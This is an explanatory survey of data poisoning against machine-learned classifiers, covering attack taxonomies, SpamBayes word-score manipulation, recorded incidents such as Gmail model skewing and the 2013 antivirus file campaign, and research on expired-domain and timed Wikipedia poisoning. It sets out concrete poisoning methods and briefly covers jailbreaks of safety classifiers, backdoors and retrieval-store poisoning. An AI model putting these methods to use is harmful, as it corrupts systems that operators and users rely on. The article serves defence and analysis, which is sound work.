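# Poisoning the training data of classifiers: how the attacks work, how common they are beside attacks on finished models, and how pipelines are defended

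## Attacks on training data and attacks on a finished classifier

A classifier is a program that puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, a malware detector sorts files into malicious and benign ones, and the safety classifiers that screen a chatbot sort prompts and answers into harmful and acceptable. A machine-learned classifier uses a sorting rule that a learning algorithm derives from examples. An attacker can tamper with the examples so that the algorithm derives a bad rule, or leave the rule alone and look for inputs that it gets wrong. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, called tampering with the training a causative attack and attacking the finished classifier an exploratory attack. The usual form of causative attack is now called data poisoning.

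### How a classifier is built and kept current

Building a classifier begins with collecting examples, such as messages from mailboxes, files from antivirus customers or pictures from the web. Most learning algorithms also need a label for each example, meaning its true category. Reviewers supply some labels by hand, and users supply others when they report a message as spam. In malware detection, the label may come from other software. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures determine its label. Some detectors need no labels. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied one that tracked traffic volumes on the 54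 links of a backbone network and flagged departures from the usual pattern.

Next the developer turns each example into numbers, or features. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that much of the early research targeted, uses the words in a message as its features. In training, it scores each word based on how often the word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. When a new message arrives, it combines the scores of the message's words, compares the result with two thresholds, and marks the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

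Many other algorithms fit their rule by minimising a sum. In the notation of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, the learner searches a set Ω of candidate classifiers for

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\rho(f)$$

Here x is an example from the training set X, y is its label, the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong prediction, and λρ(f) is a penalty for complicated rules, which discourages the algorithm from memorising its examples. An attacker's example counts in the sum like any other, so data poisoning doesn't exploit a software bug and only requires getting an example into the training set.

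The developer then tests the classifier on labelled examples held back from training and counts two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier passes as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless input that it blocks. If the counts are low enough, the developer deploys the classifier on unlabelled inputs.

Operators rarely leave a finished classifier unchanged for long. Training assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones (statisticians call this stationarity), but spammers change their wording and networks change their traffic. Operators therefore retrain on new data, every week in Huang and colleagues' experiments with the backbone detector. Retraining defends against exploratory attackers because their earlier tricks become training examples. It also gives causative attackers more opportunities. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues warned that a classifier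 which learns continuously can be steered repeatedly, and that gradual steering may be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues add that the current classifier's output often determines which new data are used in the next round of training and how they are labelled, so errors can carry over from one version to the next.

### Influence, violation and specificity

The 2006 paper sorted attacks by influence, violation and specificity. Influence is the attacker's access to the system. A causative attacker changes the training data, while an exploratory attacker only sends inputs to the finished classifier and perhaps observes its outputs. Violation is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted as harmless, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the classifier becomes unusable. In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy attacks, which extract confidential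 information, for instance about the training data. The 2010 paper ties availability mainly to false positives, while the 2006 and 2011 papers tie it to both false positives and false negatives. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which aim at one input or a handful, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any error of the right kind will do.

Barreno and colleagues illustrated the integrity and availability combinations in 2010 with a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail. In their causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first mails out a harmless message with the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two, so training on the harmless message may lead it to let the pitch through. The attack works only if the filter retrains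 before the campaign starts, and a word like "Viagra" may have appeared in too much spam for a few harmless messages to outweigh.

In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends obvious spam padded with the vocabulary of ordinary mail, and the retrained filter starts blocking ordinary mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless with access to 1% of its training messages.

The exploratory integrity attack is the most familiar kind, and Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that known attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be of this kind. The spammer misspells the words that mark a message as spam, replaces them with synonyms, or adds words typical of legitimate mail until the message gets through. The spammer needs some way to find out whether the message arrived, and the changes may make it less effective at selling.

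As an example of an exploratory availability attack, Barreno and colleagues imagined a spammer who puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge campaign, which fills the victim's inbox with bounces, out-of-office notices and angry replies. The example is awkward because these replies are not spam, so the filter makes no error by letting them through. A flood of picture attachments involves the classifier more directly, because it ties up the filter's slow image analysis. Barreno and colleagues found attacks of this kind on learning components uncommon, and suspected that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to deny service.

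An attacker with an account behind a company-wide spam filter could mount a privacy attack in two ways. In the exploratory version, they send themselves messages containing a suspected project name and see the filter's verdicts. If the name makes messages more likely to be classified as legitimate, it probably occurs in the company's own mail. In the causative version, they first plant spam containing the name in the training data. The name's score after retraining then depends on how much genuine mail containing it offsets the planted spam, so the attacker can roughly estimate how much there is. Vassilev and colleagues review work by two groups in which poisoning did improve inferences about the make-up of a training set.

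### The order of moves

Huang and colleagues describe the contest as a game between a defender and an attacker:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses two procedures: A(train) for corrupting the training data, and A(eval) for corrupting the inputs that the finished classifier will meet.
3. The defender obtains the training set D(train), with whatever A(train) has done to it, and runs the algorithm to get a classifier, f = H(D(train)).
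4. The classifier runs on the evaluation data D(eval), with whatever A(eval) has done to them, and the players compare its prediction f(x) with the true label y for every pair (x, y).

An exploratory attacker has only A(eval). The classifier f is fixed, so the attacker must find its weak spots by studying it or by querying it and reading the answers. A causative attacker also has A(train) and can shape f before looking for weak spots. In the watch example, the attacker uses A(train) to send the harmless message, which plants an error in f, and then uses A(eval) to send the pitch, which exploits that error.

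Not every causative attacker can use both. Someone who poisons SpamBayes to block a company's legitimate mail does not write that mail, so they can use only A(train). It seems too strong to say, as Vassilev and colleagues do, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. (A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen label whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels.) In 2006 Newsome and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a program that learns signatures for viruses that change their form. As Barreno and colleagues retell it, the attacker adds a spurious feature to every malicious training sample and leaves it out of the samples sent later. The learned signature requires the feature, so the later samples pass. This attacker also acts at both stages, although the second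 act is only to leave the feature out.

The attacker moves after the defender and is usually assumed to know the algorithm. Huang and colleagues base this assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Attackers differ in what else they know. In current terminology, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere between.

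### The same attacks in NIST's terms

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen, and its terms have largely replaced the Berkeley ones. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* had already used the word "poisoning" alongside the older causative and exploratory classes, which it takes from Barreno and colleagues. For classifiers, the two sets of terms correspond as follows.

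| NIST's term | What the attacker does | Older terms |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Corrupts training data to degrade the classifier across the board | Causative, availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Corrupts training data to change the verdict on a few chosen inputs | Causative, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Plants a rule in training and activates it later with a trigger | Causative, integrity |
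| Evasion | Alters an input so that the deployed classifier gets it wrong | Exploratory, integrity |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the deployed model slow and costly to run | Exploratory, availability |
| Membership inference, data reconstruction, property inference | Queries the deployed model to learn about its training data | Exploratory, privacy |
| Model extraction | Queries the deployed model to learn its architecture or parameters | Exploratory, privacy |

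The fit is imperfect in two places. Vassilev and colleagues treat privacy attacks as something that happens after deployment, so they have no separate category for a causative privacy attack. They also count "model poisoning" as poisoning. Here the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, for example by sending malicious updates to a server that combines the work of many participants (federated learning). Huang and colleagues define a causative attack by its influence over training data, so under their definition direct tampering with parameters or training code is neither causative nor exploratory. For example, a supplier mounts a causative attack by training a classifier on poisoned data and passing it on, but not by editing the finished parameters. Any count therefore needs to list direct tampering separately.

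### Borderline cases

The game provides a test for classifying attacks that neither vocabulary was designed to cover. An attack is causative if a learning algorithm runs on the attacker's material and the harm comes through the resulting classifier.

A jailbreak is a prompt that circumvents the restrictions on a language model's output. If a safety classifier screens the prompts, the attacker has to find wording that the classifier passes as harmless. This requires only query access, so it is an exploratory integrity attack, much like misspelled spam. It remains exploratory even if the attacker automates the search and makes thousands of attempts.

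Attacks on retrieval stores are also confused with attacks on training data. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means that they look up documents when a question comes in and add them to the language model's input. Someone who plants a false document in the store can change the answers for as long as it stays there. Researchers often call this poisoning, as in the title of Zou and colleagues' 2024 paper, *PoisonedRAG*, but no model trains on the document. Vassilev and colleagues list the access involved as "resource control", separately from control of training data. An assistant's memory consists of notes that it saves in one session and reads back in another. Planting false notes there is not a causative attack either, however long they last.

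Barreno and colleagues considered a similar case in their 2010 paper. An attacker forges intrusions that appear to come from an innocent host, and an intrusion-prevention system blocks that host. The block outlasts the forged traffic, but they classified the attack as exploratory because the learned model does not change. If a developer later trains a model on the stored documents, notes or logs, any text planted in them becomes training data, and an attack that works through the retrained model is causative.

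Retraining also makes it harder to tell exploratory attacks from causative ones. Any spam that slips past a filter may end up in the next training set marked as legitimate, but that alone doesn't make the evasion a poisoning attack. The attack is exploratory if the attacker had not altered the classifier that the message got past, even if the message is later used for training. It is causative if the message got through only because earlier ones had shifted the classifier, and planting those earlier messages and exploiting the shift then count as one attack. This distinction is harder to apply to real logs, since a message can look the same whether its sender meant to get through the filter or to train it.

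### Measuring an attack

Experiments on poisoning usually vary the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. An attacker who adds p examples to n clean ones has a rate of p/(n + p). Huang and colleagues tested one attack on SpamBayes starting from 10,000 messages, so a rate of 1% meant adding about 101 messages. In a set of a hundred million pictures from the web, the same rate would mean a million pictures. The rate is also suited only to attacks that insert whole examples. An attacker can't insert an extra hour into a record of network traffic but can add a little traffic to many of the hours, and Huang and colleagues measured that kind of attack by the volume added.

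Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. An availability attack aims to lower it. A careful integrity attack can leave it almost unchanged, so a good score on an ordinary test set is weak evidence that nobody has poisoned the classifier. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in which errors the classifier makes. Huang and colleagues report a SpamBayes filter that classified 98% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam correctly, and a version trained on screened data that classified 95% and 87% correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of each, accuracy would rise from 89% to 91%, but the share of legitimate mail misclassified would also rise, from 2% to 5%.

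Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's test inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. It means little without the same figure for an unpoisoned classifier. The detector on the backbone network missed 3.67% of denial-of-service attacks before it was poisoned, and 28% after an attacker who could see local traffic raised average volumes by 10%. For SpamBayes, the rate also depends on whether "unsure" counts as a success, and Huang and colleagues plot it both ways. When targeted poisoning involves a single input, each run either succeeds or fails, so the rate has to be calculated over many runs. Huang and colleagues averaged the results of 200 runs for their targeted attack on SpamBayes.

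## How poisoned data enters a pipeline, with the attempts on record

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can already alter part of the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an attacker would gain that access. The route depends on where the operator gets its examples. Attackers can send false reports to a spam filter, upload doctored files to a malware-sharing platform, talk to a chatbot that learns from its users, or put pictures and text where a web crawler will collect them. They can also publish a ready-made model or take a job labelling data.

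Public accounts of poisoning attacks often don't distinguish between three claims that need separate evidence: that someone tried to poison a system, that the poisoned data reached a training set, and that a deployed classifier changed as a result. An operator may notice an attempt from a burst of odd submissions. It has to trace those submissions through its pipeline to find out whether they reached the training set, and compare classifiers trained with and without them to find out whether they had an effect. Outsiders can rarely do either, so they depend on what the operator publishes.

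### User feedback

Spammers with accounts on an email service can send spam to those accounts and mark it as not spam, which gives them control over both the input and the label. If the filter trains on enough of these reports, it learns to let similar mail through to other users.

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam classifier. Bursztein (2018), who worked on defences against abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as not spam, and that they made at least four large-scale attempts to skew the classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He called the technique model skewing and said it was the most common kind of data poisoning that Google observed.

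This is good evidence that criminals attempt causative attacks on a deployed classifier, because it comes from the operator that received the reports. It's much weaker evidence that the attempts worked. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports entered a training set, or whether the filter let more spam through afterwards. Google probably discounted at least some of the reports, since he advises other operators to limit how much any one user or network address can contribute to training, and not to give user reports too much weight. A shift in one model also might not have changed the final verdict, because Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other techniques that Bursztein kept secret.

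Bursztein gives no price for a campaign. The main expense is probably accounts, because a sensible operator gives little weight to any single one, so an attacker needs many. He says there are busy black markets in accounts and network addresses because online services limit how much each one can do.

Attackers also use feedback against other people's legitimate content, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to sink its ranking in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He classifies these attacks as data poisoning, but the CNN case doesn't obviously meet the definition of a causative attack, because bad ratings lower an app's average directly, with no learning algorithm involved. Likewise, a platform that hides a post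 after a set number of complaints applies a fixed rule. False complaints become poisoning when the platform trains a moderation classifier on them and the classifier then blocks posts that nobody has complained about.

### Shared threat samples

Antivirus companies receive far more new files than their analysts can examine, so they exchange samples and verdicts. Many of them use VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that runs an uploaded file through many companies' detection engines and shares the results. The uploader chooses the file and can influence its label, for instance by inserting into a harmless file a fragment that the engines associate with malware. An upload costs almost nothing, and the Tor network can hide where it came from.

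ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". According to the *Case Studies Page* of the catalogue's predecessor, Christiaan Beek of the antivirus company McAfee investigated an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples of it to a sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, the same compile time, and code that was between 74% and 98% similar. The uploader had used metame, a program that rewrites a file's code, to make variants of one original. Some variants didn't run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as part of the ransomware family.

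Beek's investigation showed a change only in the labels that these companies gave to the uploaded files. The case study concludes that the variants "poisoned the dataset the ML model(s) use", but it doesn't identify a model, a round of retraining or any other file that a detector then misclassified. The labels may not even have been wrong, since a broken copy of ransomware still consists largely of ransomware code. The uploader's purpose is also unknown. Someone testing whether metame could hide ransomware from the engines would have produced much the same evidence, and that test would be an exploratory attack.

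An earlier episode is better documented. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes how unknown people manipulated the automated system behind Microsoft's antivirus software. The system collected samples, combined its own analysis with other companies' verdicts, classified each file and generated a signature, a pattern for recognising malicious files. Between 6 March and 12 April 2013, someone sent VirusTotal about 300 clean files through Tor, after inserting fragments of malware signatures into the part of each file that holds resources such as icons and text. Nobody had seen these files on a customer's computer. Many antivirus companies passed them on and wrote signatures for them. Microsoft's system misclassified them as disguised malware and produced a signature that matched clean code, and a copied signature caused a false positive at a partner.

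In August 2015, Reuters published Batchelder's account of an incident in March 2013, when many customers called because Microsoft's software had quarantined printer code. He took about six hours to discover that someone had put bad code into a legitimate printer file. The software blocked the genuine file too because it looked so much like the doctored one. This was probably part of the same campaign, since one of Batchelder and Jia's examples of crafted files is marked with the names of the printer makers Epson and Brother.

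A second wave, of about 2,000 junk files, began on 29 April 2013 and was still going on when Batchelder and Jia presented their findings that October. The files were apparently built to exploit a weak type of signature that identified a file by a short checksum. If a junk file had the same checksum as a legitimate program, a signature for one would match the other. Microsoft narrowly avoided flagging a legitimate program this way. Two of the junk files turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products, which gave antivirus companies a reason to detect harmless files.

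Whether the printer incident counts as data poisoning depends on whether generating signatures counts as learning. The system may not have been a statistical classifier of the kind that most poisoning research examines, but it derived a detection rule from examples, as the signature learner Polygraph did, and the rule then blocked a file that the attacker hadn't uploaded. If that counts as learning, the incident is the best-documented case of poisoned data entering a pipeline and changing a deployed detector. Batchelder and Jia also searched three months of records for signs that someone had used the same weaknesses against a chosen victim. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

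The attack took little work partly because antivirus companies copied one another, so an error made by a few detectors could spread to others without further effort by the attacker. Kaspersky Lab had demonstrated this in a 2010 experiment. According to Reuters, the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. (Kaspersky Lab (2015) gives the number of uploaded files as 20.) Boris Sharov, the head of the rival Russian company Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web gave a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them at first, and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web's own product never had.

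Nobody has established who sent the doctored files. Two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had run a secret campaign against competitors for more than ten years, which peaked between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky Lab denied this and said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown party's uploads caused false positives. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. But the attempts themselves are hard to doubt, since several companies reported them. AVG's former chief technology officer recalled waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, ending at the start of 2013.

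Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) have since applied the idea to machine-learned detectors. Their AndroVenom method adds small malicious patterns to benign Android apps so that antivirus engines label the apps as malware, and classifiers trained on those labels learn from the errors. This is a research demonstration, not a recorded attack, but it makes the 2013 episode more relevant to current classifiers, many of which learn from the same crowd-sourced labels.

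### Learning from live interaction

A system that keeps learning from its users lets every user add to its training data. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, Microsoft designed Tay to imitate the speech of a stereotypical young woman and hoped it would become smarter through its conversations. Users chose what they wrote to Tay and needed only time to do it.

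Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release because it was posting offensive remarks. The *Case Studies Page* lists this as a poisoning attack in which ordinary users coordinated to exploit Tay's feedback loop and poison its training data, making its conversation algorithms produce more offensive material. This may be right, but the entry doesn't explain how the training worked, which messages Tay was trained on, or whether the model had updated before the offensive posts appeared.

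A chatbot can produce offensive output without learning it from users. Press coverage at the time described a "repeat after me" function that let users put their own words into Tay's posts. A chatbot can also take its tone from earlier messages in the same conversation, which it processes as input without training on them. Exploiting either would be an exploratory attack by the test used here. Unprovoked offensive replies would be better evidence of poisoning, especially if Microsoft had traced them to a change in the model.

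So Tay was clearly the target of coordinated abuse, but it is doubtful that the abuse was a training-time attack. Tay also generated text rather than classifying inputs, so it isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned a classifier. The same route would work against a moderation classifier that updated itself on unscreened user messages.

### Web scraping

Publishers often release large image datasets as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it difficult to distribute the pictures themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million images. Whoever controls an address can replace the picture after the publisher has compiled the list. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address. The attacker can't change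 the caption, which is fixed in the list, but can choose addresses whose captions suit their purpose.

The easiest way to gain control of images in a dataset is to buy expired domain names. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They estimated that less than $60 a year would buy control over at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller set of celebrity faces from 2014. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control over 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting them and some domains had lapsed in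 that time.

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged requests for images. They counted a network address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each domain, and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. Even under these strict conditions, they identified more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. Their server returned an error message in place of each image, so they poisoned no data.

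Carlini and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could poison a model by controlling only the pictures and not their captions. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. They trained a version of CLIP on the result. CLIP learns to match pictures with text and can then classify pictures by comparing them with category names. The poisoned model gave a chosen picture the attacker's category in 60% of attempts. In a separate test, a targeted attack made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They carried out this attack, too, only on local copies.

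They also looked for real attackers, treating a domain as suspicious if both its pictures and its owner had changed since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset of about 3.3 million images, a comparison of how similar the pictures looked turned up one such domain. It belonged to a speculator who served advertisements in place of the images. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but they examined only a sample of a few thousand of the more than four million domains that hosted at least one changed picture. The search would also have missed anyone who broke into a website without buying the domain. This suggests that expired domains weren't an obvious, widespread source of poison in these two datasets in 2022, though it doesn't rule out that someone had used them.

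Attackers can poison text datasets by timing edits to Wikipedia, which many developers train on. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors often remove vandalism within minutes. Developers usually download official snapshots instead of copying the live site. Wikipedia starts these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each one records an article as it stood when the copying program reached it. An attacker who edits the article just before then can get false text into the snapshot, even if an editor removes it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning poisoning. Because the attacker writes the text, they also control any label that a developer later derives from it.

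The timing is predictable because several programs copy articles in order of their identification numbers, at much the same speed each time. If the previous snapshot began at time t₀,prev and reached article i at time tᵢ,prev, and the new one begins at t₀, the predicted time for the article is

$$\hat{t}_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

An article copied five hours into the last snapshot should therefore be copied about five hours into the next. Wikipedia doesn't publish when each article was copied, but Carlini and colleagues could narrow down the time by checking which timestamped edits had made it into the previous snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could usually predict the next copying time to within an hour. About 32% of reversions take longer than an hour.

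An edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot or so early that an editor removes it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit survives, and an attacker who cares about one article can try again. The researchers describe it as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but that would require editing nearly every article within a day, which they acknowledge rate limits and bans would prevent. Across the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers calculated all these figures from Wikipedia's logs and made no edits themselves.

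Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that downloaders can discard any image that no longer matches. The publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, responded by adding hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Hashes protect only people who check them, and many download scripts lacked that ability. PubFig and FaceScrub already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them.

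Checking hashes also rejects harmless pictures, because website owners resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who insisted on a match would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. That may be one reason adoption has been patchy. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, among them Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report a change to the snapshot procedure.

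A false web page can also affect an AI system without entering a training set. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, that speed suggests the chatbots found the page through live search, not in their training data.

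### Deliberate public poisoning

Some people poison web data openly, as a protest or to protect their work. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists make small changes to a picture before they post it. A person sees little difference, but an image generator that trains on enough such pictures learns to associate a word with the wrong kind of object. The artist controls the picture and often its caption, and altering the picture takes only computing time. Nightshade's developers demonstrated the effect on models that they trained or fine-tuned themselves, so it remains unclear whether altered pictures have affected a commercial generator. A company may filter them out, or collect too few for any one word. An effect on a generator also wouldn't necessarily carry over to a classifier.

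The Poison Fountain project started in January 2026 with a broader aim. Futurism, citing a report in *The Register*, described it as an attempt to sabotage AI models through the data that technology companies' crawlers collect. According to Red Hot Cyber, five people are involved, some of whom work for major AI companies. They ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to pages the group controls, which contain program code with hard-to-spot logic errors. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the organisers were encouraged by research on how little malicious data an attack may need.

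That research, published by Anthropic in October 2025, is a poor guide to the project's chances. It concerned a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish when a particular phrase appears. A model can learn such a rule from a few documents because nothing else in its training data contradicts it. Faulty code competes with a huge amount of working code, so making a model worse at programming in general should take many more documents. This is an inference, and the organisers may yet get enough websites to join.

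Coverage from the week of the launch couldn't have shown an effect on models, because developers first have to crawl the pages, leave them in after filtering and finish training on them. A crawler's visit shows only that the first step took place. For classifiers, the project matters mainly because it shows that people with some knowledge of the industry are willing to poison shared data indiscriminately. A safety classifier built on a language model inherits whatever that model learned, but code with subtle errors has no obvious connection to judging whether a prompt is harmful.

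### Pretrained models and hired labellers

Many developers take a model that someone else trained and adapt it with their own examples. The supplier of that model controlled the inputs, the labels and the training procedure, and can plant a backdoor without touching the developer's data. The attacker has to either produce a model that works well enough for people to want it or gain access to one they already use.

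Access of the second kind may be easy to get. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which are online stores of packaged software. About 70% let outsiders write to them, and together they contained 1,453 AI models. These figures measure exposure and aren't evidence that anyone tampered with the models. Replacing a model's parameters would also be direct tampering rather than data poisoning. Trend Micro nevertheless submitted a case involving a model in a cloud container to MITRE ATLAS and describes it as a "real-world data poisoning attack".

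A similar confusion appears in Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a page by another security company. It cites the discovery in May 2026 of malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Such malware attacks the computer of whoever downloads it, and finding it isn't evidence that the repository held a poisoned model. The incident does suggest that a malicious upload can become popular before anyone catches it, which would help somebody distributing a backdoored classifier.

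Hired labellers control only the labels, because the operator chooses the inputs. The operator pays them for the work, so an attack costs them no money, though they risk losing the job. A single labeller's influence depends on how many examples they handle and whether colleagues label the same ones independently. At least one industry survey includes a report of labellers sabotaging data, but such a report can't show how the bad labels affected a classifier. Intent may also be hard to prove, because a careless labeller and a malicious one can produce the same wrong labels.

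### The cases compared

In the table, "not shown" means that the public account of a case doesn't settle the question. The operator may know more.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Was poisoning attempted? | Did it reach a training set? | Did it change a deployed classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "not spam" reports in Gmail, 2017–18 | Inputs and labels | Yes, at least four large campaigns | Not shown | Not shown |
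| Doctored clean files sent to antivirus companies, 2013 | Inputs, and labels indirectly | Yes | Yes, if signature generation counts as training | Yes, with the same proviso: it blocked genuine printer code |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | Inputs | Possibly; the purpose is unknown | Claimed, but no model identified | Not shown; only the labels of the uploaded files |
| Tay, 2016 | Inputs | Coordinated abuse, perhaps not aimed at training | Claimed, but not shown | No classifier involved; the cause of the offensive posts is unclear |
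| Expired domains in image datasets | Inputs, with fixed captions | By researchers only; they found no malicious case in two datasets | Only in the researchers' own copy | Only in an experiment |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | Inputs, and any labels derived from them | No; researchers calculated the odds | No | No |
| Nightshade, since 2024 | Inputs, and often captions | Yes, openly | Not shown for commercial models | Not shown; aimed at image generators |
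| Poison Fountain, since January 2026 | Inputs | Yes, openly | Not shown | Not shown; aimed at language models |
| Malware in a Hugging Face repository, 2026 | The published files | Not shown; malware isn't data poisoning | Not shown | Not shown |
| Sabotage by hired labellers | Labels | Reported in a survey | Not shown | Not shown |

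## Making a classifier worse overall or shifting it over time

An attacker who can add examples to a training set still has to decide what to put in them. For a simple learning algorithm, the attacker can work this out by hand. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes with messages that the filter correctly learned as spam. Their attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and could not choose its label. The Gmail spammers had more control, because they could also report their own mail as "not spam".

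### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. A score near 1 means the word occurs almost entirely in spam, and a score near 0 means it occurs almost entirely in legitimate mail.

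A word that has appeared once, in a spam message, would get a raw score of 1 on very little evidence. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score towards a neutral value x:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s + N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s + N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the strength of the pull. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1, which amounts to adding one imaginary message with a score of 0.5.

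Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is 2/22, or about 0.09, and smoothing raises this to 0.11, so the word is good evidence of legitimate mail. The attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word, and the filter learns them as spam. The word now appears in 102 of 5,100 spam messages and still in 20 of 5,000 legitimate ones, so its raw and smoothed scores both rise to about 0.83, which makes it evidence of spam.

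The same 100 messages have much less effect on commoner words, even words that started with the same balance of spam and legitimate mail:

| Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Smoothed score before | Smoothed score after 100 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

An attacker can easily shift a spam filter's score for a rare word, but poisoning one such word achieves little because few messages contain it. Huang and colleagues point out that most words are rare and that an ordinary message is likely to contain several of them, so an attacker who poisons all the rare words at once will affect most mail.

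To classify a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the n scores using a statistical test devised by Ronald Fisher:

$$I = \frac{1 + H - S}{2}, \qquad H = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \log f(w)\Big)$$

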